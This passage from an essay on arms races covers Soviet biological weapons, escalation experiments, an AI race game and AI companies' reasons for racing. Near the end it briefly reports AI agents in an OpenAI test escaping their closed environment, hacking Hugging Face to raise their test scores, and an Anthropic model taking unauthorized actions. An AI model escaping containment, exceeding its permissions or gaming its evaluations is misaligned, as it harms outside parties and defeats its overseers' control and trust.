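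*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that the renunciation was also a misleading message to poorer countries that germ weapons had little military use. This doesn't fit very well with Nixon's statement, which warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and of global epidemics. Meselson says it is a myth that American experts thought the weapons ineffective, but a useful one, because people who believe it have less reason to build them.

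### The secret Soviet expansion

The Soviet program was older than the American one, but by the late 1960s it was making little progress. Joseph Stalin and his successor had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, which held back Soviet genetics for a generation. One of the program's scientists said that the military had considered ending it (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Then, sometime between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger program that would use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war.

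In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The secret Soviet program eventually included five military facilities and a network of nearly 50 institutes and production plants, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Others worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) describes the Soviet program's capabilities as far greater than those of any other known program.

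In the spring of 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which the wind carried over part of the city and six villages. Statecraft gives a death toll of 66 to 300. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but Meselson, whom the CIA had brought in to help assess the outbreak, still called the Soviet explanation plausible in 1988.

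The full size of the Soviet program became known abroad only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and he ordered the offensive work to stop. Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the program was purely defensive.

Russia also submitted a declaration under the treaty in 1992. Meselson says it described the factories as standby plants, which would make weapons only if Moscow ordered them to, and points out that the treaty doesn't forbid building such plants. But standby plants can't explain Sverdlovsk, where the spores came from a plant that was already producing them.

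When Nixon announced his decision, he said that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programs and that the United States would not be vulnerable to surprise. The first defector arrived nearly twenty years later with information that surprised the United States.

### Whether Moscow believed Nixon

Soviet officials told their own scientists that the renunciation was false. Former weapons scientists recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was still developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and complained that the visit was superficial. *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), a history blog article, argues that the Soviets assumed the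 Americans were cheating because they themselves would have cheated.

American agents had also encouraged the Soviets to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that the deception continued after Nixon's announcement. A double agent told Moscow that a covert American weapons program was still running, and other American agencies did not know about the deception.

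In their standard history of the Soviet program, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). They think a false belief about American anthrax work may have led to the huge expansion of the Soviet anthrax program, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

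It is less clear that Soviet leaders were fooled. The United States had destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists, and Zilinskas has no doubt that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth, though they may not have passed it on. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to get money for weapons. The question can't be settled because the Soviet documents are still secret and the scientists who have spoken were too junior to know how the leaders decided.

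Some of the push for a bigger Soviet program came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and wanted to revive Soviet biology. He saw Western genetics pulling further ahead and probably concluded that only a military argument would bring in money quickly. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate of the new program. Heisenberg had similarly won money for German uranium research by pointing to what the Americans were probably doing.

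Meselson offers three guesses about why the Soviet program continued. Soviet leaders may have seen the renunciation as a trick to keep them in second place, since the United States had already tested its weapons and knew they worked. They may have believed it and gone ahead anyway, as a hedge against weaknesses elsewhere in their forces. Or the program may have continued without much review from above, as the American one had for 15 years. He finds the third guess somewhat appealing, but it is hard to reconcile with Zilinskas's account, in which the decision to expand came from the highest political level.

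The Soviet Union would probably have expanded its program even if the United States had kept its own. A secret decree of 1967 had already called for Soviet preparations to match the American ones, and a real American program would have made it easier for Ovchinnikov to argue for the Soviet program. The racing argument's prediction that the rival will go ahead was therefore correct. But this case doesn't show how the Soviets would have responded to a renunciation they had no reason to doubt, because the United States was undermining its own renunciation.

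### Whether stopping brought defeat

Stopping also did not leave the United States at the Soviet Union's mercy, contrary to what the racing argument implies. For about two decades the Soviet Union had by far the largest biological weapons program in the world, but there is no sign that the program won it any concessions from the United States. The program was still running when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

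The American nuclear arsenal is the obvious reason, since a biological attack big enough to cripple the United States would have risked nuclear retaliation. Secrecy also limited what the Soviets could do with their weapons. They couldn't easily threaten others with weapons they denied having, and open threats would have exposed their breach of the treaty.

The peace that followed is imperfect evidence that the renunciation was safe, because the superpowers never fought a war in which biological weapons might have mattered. According to the 1969 intelligence estimate, the Soviets were unlikely to start a war with such weapons but might use them later in one. In that case, the Americans would have needed vaccines, treatments and warning systems far more than biological weapons of their own, and Nixon's decision allowed defensive research to continue.

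Continuing the program might even have made the United States less safe. Virtual Biosecurity Center notes that almost every line of research in the Soviet program after 1972 followed something visible in the American program before 1969. The Defense Department had carelessly published technical details of its weapons, which the Soviets apparently copied. The fear that other countries would learn from the American program was thus well founded, although the best-documented case is the main rival rather than a poor country. Meselson believes, though nobody can check, that many more countries would have started vigorous programs if the United States had continued its own.

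The danger from biological weapons probably grew after the United States renounced them in 1969, because the Soviet Union was trying to make germs deadlier and producing them in large quantities. Supporters of racing are right that one side's restraint may do little to reduce the total risk, but in this case an American program would have added to the risk without protecting anyone.

### If the weapon had been decisive

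The United States gave up biological weapons easily because it expected to lose little by coming second. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 and a country that quits gives up an even chance of it. If second place is worth 95, quitting means an expected loss of 2.5, and even slight harm from the country's own program is reason enough to stop. If second place is worth 20, the expected loss is 40. Nixon's advisers thought they were close to the first situation. Someone who expects a technology to give its owner lasting dominance is in the second, and has little reason to be reassured by the American experience after 1969.

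The United States could rely on its nuclear deterrent when it gave up biological weapons, but a state could not rely on that deterrent against a technology able to disable it. The United States could also tolerate the two to three years that Wheeler estimated it would take to reopen Pine Bluff, because nothing depended on having the weapons sooner. In a race where a lead of months was decisive, the same delay could mean defeat.

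Nixon's advisers considered what the Soviets might be doing separately from how much falling behind would harm the United States, and they did not treat evidence of a Soviet program as enough reason to keep an American one. They also kept enough research going to guard against a technical surprise. A government facing a more powerful technology could usefully follow the same method, though it might well reach a different answer. If it decided to stop, it would need to make sure that none of its own agencies was telling the rival that it hadn't.

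The United States could accept a convention without inspections because a country that cheated stood to gain so little. A treaty on a decisive technology would need better verification, because two decades of undetected cheating could decide the contest. This is why verification matters so much more in proposals for agreements on AI.

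## Experiments on sunk costs and falling behind

Experimenters can put hundreds of people into the same small contest and change one condition at a time, whereas historians can't rerun 1941 to see whether Tojo would have accepted withdrawal if fewer soldiers had died in China. But experimenters can offer only small prizes and can't threaten anyone with ruin. Their studies test two explanations for why people stay in a race that is going badly. People may want to justify what they have already spent, or they may be reacting to a rival who is getting ahead.

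### The dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik described the best-known of these contests in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Suppose bids rise by five cents at a time and only Ann and Ben are still bidding, with Ben in front. The table shows Ann's choice at four points.

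| Ann's bid | Ben's bid | If Ann stops | If Ann outbids Ben by 5 cents and he stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.10 | Loses $0.05 | Gains $0.85 |
| $0.45 | $0.50 | Loses $0.45 | Gains $0.45 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | Loses $0.95 | Loses $0.05 |
| $1.95 | $2.00 | Loses $1.95 | Loses $1.05 |

In every row, Ann does 90 cents better by bidding again if Ben then stops. The money she has already bid doesn't affect the comparison, because she owes it either way. Each time, she risks another 10 cents for a chance at a dollar, so bidding makes sense if she thinks Ben is more than 10% likely to stop.

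Ben reasons the same way on his turn. Once Ann bids 55 cents, she and Ben together owe more than a dollar, and once either bids a dollar, neither can make a profit. If Ben gives up after Ann bids $2.05, she loses $1.05, he loses $2, and the auctioneer collects $4.05 for a dollar bill. Shubik wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. He recommended holding the auction at a party, where "the propensity to calculate does not settle in" until at least two people have bid (quoted in *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011).

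The auction can trap even bidders who completely ignore sunk costs, though people often treat it as an example of the sunk cost fallacy. Their mistake may be to start without thinking about how the bidding will end, or to keep overestimating the chance that the other bidder will quit. Japan's leaders made a similar bet when they hoped that the Americans would lose the will to fight.

The psychologist Allan Teger ran the auction many times and described the results in a 1980 book, *Too Much Invested to Quit*. Bidding usually went past a dollar. Bidders tended to start out wanting to make money, but later wanted to recover their losses or avoid being beaten. *Factors Affecting Entrapment in Escalating Conflicts* (Brockner, Rubin and colleagues, 1982) also describes motives that change as a conflict goes on, and suggests that the same influence may have different effects at different stages.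 For example, a reminder of the costs might discourage people before the first bid but do little once they mainly want to win.

### What rational bidders would do

In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (1986), Barry O'Neill worked out how rational players would bid if they knew each other's budgets. If each has $2.50, whoever bids that much first wins, because the other can't go higher. A bidder who already owes $1.55 would be willing to jump to $2.50, because it would win a dollar for another 95 cents. A trailing rival would have to pay at least a dollar more to reach $2.50 first, and any smaller raise would provoke the jump. A bidder who leads at $1.55 has therefore effectively won.

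By the same reasoning, a bidder who owes 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55, so leading at 60 cents is also as good as having won. The first player should therefore open with 60 cents and the second should not bid, so the first player wins the dollar and makes 40 cents. O'Neill concludes that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, is "not innately a trap" and depends on some irrationality in the bidders.

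This solution requires the players to know exactly how much money each has. Its opening bid is 95 cents if both have $2.85, but 5 cents if both have $2.90. An opening bid that would end the auction in one case would lead to escalation in the other. States rarely know how much a rival is willing to spend, so they could escalate by mistake even if both were rational.

Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, return to Shubik's original rules. They find that rational players can escalate in some equilibria, but that the auctioneer's expected revenue never exceeds a dollar. For example, suppose two players have bid 5 and 10 cents, and whoever is behind has a 10% chance of giving up at each turn. Neither can gain by changing strategy, because a 10% chance of winning a dollar is worth exactly the 10 cents that each raise costs. The bidding would pass a dollar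 in about 14% of auctions.

Rational stubbornness could therefore explain an occasional expensive auction, but not a regular pattern like Teger's. Bidders may also want to see the other person lose, a motive that resembles the enmity in the 2013 race model. If beating Ben is worth an extra 50 cents to Ann, she should keep bidding as long as she thinks he is more than about 7% likely to quit. This desire to win makes a long auction more likely, and it may grow as the bidding goes on.

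O'Neill thinks the auction resembles international escalation because governments also commit resources they can't recover, though he notes differences. One is that the auction has no catastrophe. The worst outcome for a bidder is to spend everything and come second, so the auction can show how a contest becomes wasteful but not how people behave when continuing might destroy both sides.

### Throwing good money after bad

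The psychologist Barry Staw ran an experiment without a rival. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he had 240 business students play an executive at a company in financial trouble. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one of its two divisions. Some students chose the division, while others learned that someone else had chosen it. Staw then told them that five years had passed and that the chosen division had done either well or badly. The students now had another $20 million to split between the divisions however they liked.

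Students who had made the first choice gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly and 46% (about $9 million) if it had done well. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the first choice. Staw argued that people who feel responsible for a failure put more money in to justify their original decision.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, point out that the students had too little information to judge which division would use the money better, so either choice could be reasonable. (This is not the Armstrong who co-wrote the 2013 race model.) A struggling division might benefit more from investment than one that had already recovered. But knowing who made the first choice doesn't help a student predict future profits, so the effect of responsibility is harder to defend as good judgment.

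The escalation effect is also harder to reproduce. When other researchers repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, their 96 participants put only 46% of the money into the failing division. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek used Staw's materials but changed the investment to advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons, their 365 participants gave an average of 54% of the money to their first choice after bad results and 55% after good ones, and no comparison showed a significant escalation effect.

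Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers used a Polish translation of Staw's original scenario in a replication published in *Economics and Business Review* (2021). Their 365 participants gave more money to successful divisions than to failing ones, and it made no difference who had made the first decision. Unlike the replicators, Staw had asked his students to justify their first choice in writing, which might have made them more committed to it.

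Other results are less negative. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this failure alongside a 2022 replication with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings. The study was pre-registered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before running it.

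Białek and colleagues acknowledge the long published record of escalation effects, including a 2012 meta-analysis. But pooling results from many studies can't fully correct for experiments that found nothing and stayed unpublished. They also cite an experiment in which the same people showed the usual sunk cost effect in imaginary scenarios but the opposite effect in a task that measured their behavior. Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but not dependably enough to assume that any leader who has spent a great deal will keep going.

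### When stopping has a real cost

A person who continues with a failing project may also have good reasons. Large projects often lose money for years before they produce anything, so early losses are weak evidence of failure. Past spending may have brought a project close to completion, as it had with the Manhattan Project by late 1944. A company that cancels an order for AI data centers may have to pay a penalty, which is a cost of stopping.

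Stopping can also harm a person's reputation. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three pre-registered experiments with 3,888 participants. Observers considered people who had escalated their commitment more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. This trust was partly justified, because people who escalated also behaved in a more trustworthy way afterward. A leader may therefore lose support for abandoning a project even when that is the right decision.

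In *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, Mattei (2026) similarly argues that social pressure explains more of this behavior than reasoning errors do. In three pre-registered studies, people persisted mainly to protect their reputations and relationships, especially when others had also invested. The effect faded when there was no audience and no obligation to anyone. This suggests a leader might find it easier to stop if someone else could announce the decision or share the blame, which is roughly what Japan's army and navy each wanted from the other in October 1941.

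Keeping an ally's trust might benefit the whole country enough to justify some wasted spending, but a leader's standing at home can't justify a serious risk to everyone else. These experiments also involved money rather than lives, so they show that persistence can bring social rewards but not how far a person would go to get them.

Mistakes on past projects may also influence a decision, even though they aren't part of the current project's sunk cost. In two experiments with managers responsible for innovation, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having given up too early on a promising project can make a manager hold on longer to the next failing one. Having once persisted with a failing project affected later decisions differently. A government that has once let a rival get ahead might overcorrect as the managers who gave up too early did, though these experiments didn't test governments.

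### A two-player AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a race directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. Han had helped develop the 2019 model of a race with many rounds. The two researchers recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, and each participant played a company competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covered 338 people.

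In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability depended on how often that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. In the 60% version, a winner who had played unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Players who tied for first each faced their own risk, and losers faced none.

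The table shows how many points one player could expect to earn if both players made the same choice in every round, based on Fernández Domingos and Han's payoff formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, and both players gain slightly if both are unsafe. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form a stag hunt. Against an unsafe rival, always playing unsafe beats always playing safe until the maximum risk reaches 92%. The payoffs would form a prisoner's dilemma between about 13% and 51%, but none of the three versions covered that range.

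Players could also vary their choices, and in the 90% version they could expect to score more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, someone who plays safe once and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind. That player loses the prize but avoids all risk, and can expect about 17 points instead of 7.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han had pre-registered two main predictions: people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk would predict how often they played unsafe. They measured those attitudes by having each participant choose among six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points.

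The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants played unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. Someone who played unsafe at that rate throughout the 90% version and won would have had about a 51% chance of losing everything. Many players were therefore willing to risk a probable setback to win, at least when only a few pounds were involved. Players who had chosen riskier gambles were no more likely than others to play unsafe.

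The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its participants played unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But the three versions ran at different times and attracted different people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version, 43% in the 90% version and 23% in the 60% version. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between versions were no longer significant.

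They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. In one analysis, a rival's unsafe move more than doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round. For a player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, that would raise the chance to about 70%.

This pattern fits the stag hunt, in which it makes sense to race against someone who is racing. But the experiment doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's, because both depended on what had happened earlier in the race. In the pre-registered type of analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

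The study's evidence about falling behind, the subject of its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After playing unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to be more likely than those behind to play unsafe again. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that a player who is behind may break a period of mutual restraint, but not to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless in general.

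### Private risk and shared catastrophe

A setback in this experiment affected only the player who suffered it, unlike the catastrophe in the argument for racing. The results therefore can't show how people respond when holding back doesn't protect them.

A shared risk would change the best choice in the 90% version. If a single setback, caused by the winner, wiped out both players' earnings, someone who deliberately finished half a step behind an unsafe rival would expect about 2 points, compared with 7 for playing unsafe all the way. Finishing second would no longer protect a player, so the experiment might understate the pressure to keep up with a reckless rival. But some people who gamble freely with their own money might be more careful if they could also lose someone else's.

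The stakes were also very small. Participants received £2 and could earn up to £5 more. A person may enjoy gambling with a couple of pounds but behave very differently when lives depend on the outcome. A leader also has advisers and time to deliberate, whereas participants had two minutes for each decision. Leaders may still show a similar pattern, but the experiment alone is weak evidence that they do.

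### Role-playing the race

Simulation games are less controlled but can include negotiation, domestic politics and surprises. The most useful recent study, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), draws on 43 sessions over four years of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about possible futures of AI.

The facilitators found that races destabilized the simulated world, and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them. Companies' interests conflicted with governments' interests, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These observations suggest that players who can talk to each other don't simply race to the end, though their agreements may not hold without enforcement.

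Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on facilitators' observations rather than on a comparison between groups playing under different rules. The games' designers also had to decide how dangerous AI would be and how much cooperation would help. If the rules make racing dangerous, it isn't surprising that races end badly. The games are better evidence of how people negotiate under those assumptions than of whether the assumptions are true.

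Combining the two methods would be a useful next step. Fernández Domingos and Han's players could see each other's moves but couldn't make agreements, and the researchers suggest testing commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns. An experiment could make a setback hurt both players, let some pairs agree to play safe before the first round, and compare them with pairs who had no chance to agree.

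## AI companies that fear what they are building

Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's race risked a few pounds, while the people who run the leading AI companies have kept building despite saying that their race could end human civilization. They have explained their reasons at length in interviews, essays and emails, so their reasoning is easier to examine than that of most leaders who have taken risks this large.

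### What the leaders say about the odds

People in the AI industry call the probability of an AI disaster "p(doom)". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean human extinction by this, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control, so two people's figures may describe different events. The heads of four leading companies have described the odds as follows:

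| Leader | Occasion | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Podcast interview, October 2023 | A 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Axios summit, September 2025 | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Abundance Summit, March 2024 | A chance of "about 10% or 20%" that AI ends humanity |
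| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Interview with StrictlyVC, January 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Lex Fridman's podcast, July 2025 | The risk is "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible" |

Altman and Hassabis gave no figure, and Hassabis explained that a number would suggest more precision than anyone has.

The leaders who made these statements accept a chance of catastrophe but do not think it the likelier outcome. Amodei's highest figure leaves a 75% chance of avoiding one, and Musk added in 2024 that the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. Altman came closest to expecting catastrophe when he said at a conference in June 2015 that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was at least half joking, and OpenAI did not yet exist. The chance these leaders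 accept is still enormous. Amodei's lower figure is more than 30,000 times the three-in-a-million limit that Compton named for the atomic bomb.

People at AI companies may be more pessimistic in private than in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press but express fear in private. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his post almost in full. The post gives no figures for what they privately believe, and their fear does not necessarily mean they expect a catastrophe, since a person can be very afraid of something they think has a one-in-five chance of happening.

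These estimates are rough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave CNN a figure of 10 to 20% in August 2026 and said in the same interview that anybody who offers such an estimate is "just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the percentages aren't based on data and make a guess sound scientific. That is a good reason to distrust their precision, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. None of these statements includes the figure that matters most to the argument for racing, which is the risk a company adds by taking part.

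Amodei thinks his company's part in the race can make that number negative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that with the right choices it can be "very small". On this view, an estimate of 25% is largely a forecast that people will choose badly, and a company that chooses well can lower the risk.

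### "Someone other than Google"

The oldest reason for building AI is that someone else will. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, the year before. Altman asked whether his start-up program should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December, and the emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

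The founders soon feared each other as well. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's leaders, wrote to Musk that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that they therefore thought it a bad idea to give Musk enough control over OpenAI to become a dictator himself. Musk left the board in 2018. In March 2023 he set up xAI and signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

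Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. He writes that he wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully, and that this would leave the world at less risk than if Anthropic did not exist.

Three times in eight years, people who worried about who was building AI responded by starting another company to build it. Each founder may have been right about the others, but they cannot all have been the safest developer. This is the difficulty with Tan's saviour premium. In most of the race models, adding competitors also increases the danger.

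Events in 2022 give some support to the prediction that others would go ahead. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, that spring and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, which started the race that Anthropic had hoped not to start. But Google had also been keeping a chatbot from the public, partly to protect its reputation. It hurried its own products out only after ChatGPT appeared, so OpenAI, which was founded so that Google would not be first, had made Google move faster.

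OpenAI's 2018 charter included a plan for ending such a race. The company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which perhaps best fits that description, are each other's main rivals.

### A careful company at the front

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

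Amodei insists that this strategy does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Both accounts could be accurate, since employees' reasons for working long hours may differ from their company's strategy. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works better for the company in front and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

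In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic makes a bad trade by drawing others into a race to superintelligence in order to draw them into a race for better safety, because he considers even the best current safety practice badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place. That seems right, so the hope of setting an example is a good reason to be a large and respected AI company but a weaker reason to try to lead.

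Another reason to keep building is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. In 2023 Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that nobody could make much progress on them without such systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still agrees with that argument for 2023, writing that slowing down then to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research. He now sees the need for models to study as a reason to stay at the current frontier for a while, which is partly why he changed his mind about slowing down.

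The potential benefits of AI are another reason to continue. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay more directly than most. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could save many of them, a year's delay would be terrible.

Lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the roughly eight billion people alive today, without counting future generations. A year's delay that achieved this would be worthwhile even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce" the risk. The benefits of AI are a strong reason to build it eventually, but they don't explain why companies are rushing.

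### Money, status and the wish to see it happen

The leaders' stated reasons may not be their only ones. In a private 2017 diary that also came out in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the September email warning Musk about dictatorship, he and Sutskever also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. These remarks come from one tense negotiation, but they are useful because nobody wrote them for the public.

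Financial motive explains some of the history poorly, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. It explains the present better, now that the companies' staff hold shares worth a great deal. In January 2026 Amodei himself wrote of a "trap", which Quartz summarized as the trillions of dollars at stake.

Another possible motive is the hope of a longer life. Altman invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. Someone who expects AI to cure aging might fear dying just before it does. But Altman and Amodei are in their early forties, Hassabis is 50 and Musk is 55, and an American man at any of these ages has less than a 1% chance of dying in a given year. Even someone who cared only about his own survival would do better to wait a year if waiting lowered the risk of catastrophe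 by one percentage point. A man of 80 would have more reason to hurry, since his yearly chance of dying is about 5%.

Musk has expressed something closer to fatalism. At the launch of his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". A person who thinks he can't change the outcome loses nothing by taking part, and may satisfy his curiosity. Many of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had also stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work.

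Ordinary employees have better grounds for that feeling. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes Coxon as one of hundreds of similar researchers. While he was at OpenAI, a friend urged him to leave pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, because it might be dangerous for the world. He stayed, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje* reports that he later described colleagues who would welcome an international body that enforced a sensible pace, but feel they must hurry because others would be faster and less careful.

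### The attempt to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents inside a closed environment. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that the agents exploited a flaw in an internal service to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that raised their test scores.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced it with 1,224 signatures, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the resulting acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown,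 but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, find three claims implicit in the letter: that the companies are close to automating their own research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. A skeptic can reject any of these claims, but a signatory who accepts all three is describing a race that no participant can safely leave on its own, and is asking someone outside the race to make leaving possible.

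Both companies did pause training briefly that summer. Kahn (2026) mentions that OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, a model called Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

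Coxon resigned on 8 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Several reports changed this to "this decade" or "by 2030", a much more alarming claim. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence that might come from AI improving itself, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for it.

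Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Two other researchers had left Anthropic's safety work earlier in the year with similar concerns, Mrinank Sharma in February and Joe Benton in late August, but neither drew nearly as much attention. Rotblat had to keep his reasons for leaving Los Alamos secret, and his departure changed nothing. Coxon's case suggests that an employee who has little effect by quitting may sometimes have a large one by publicly explaining why.

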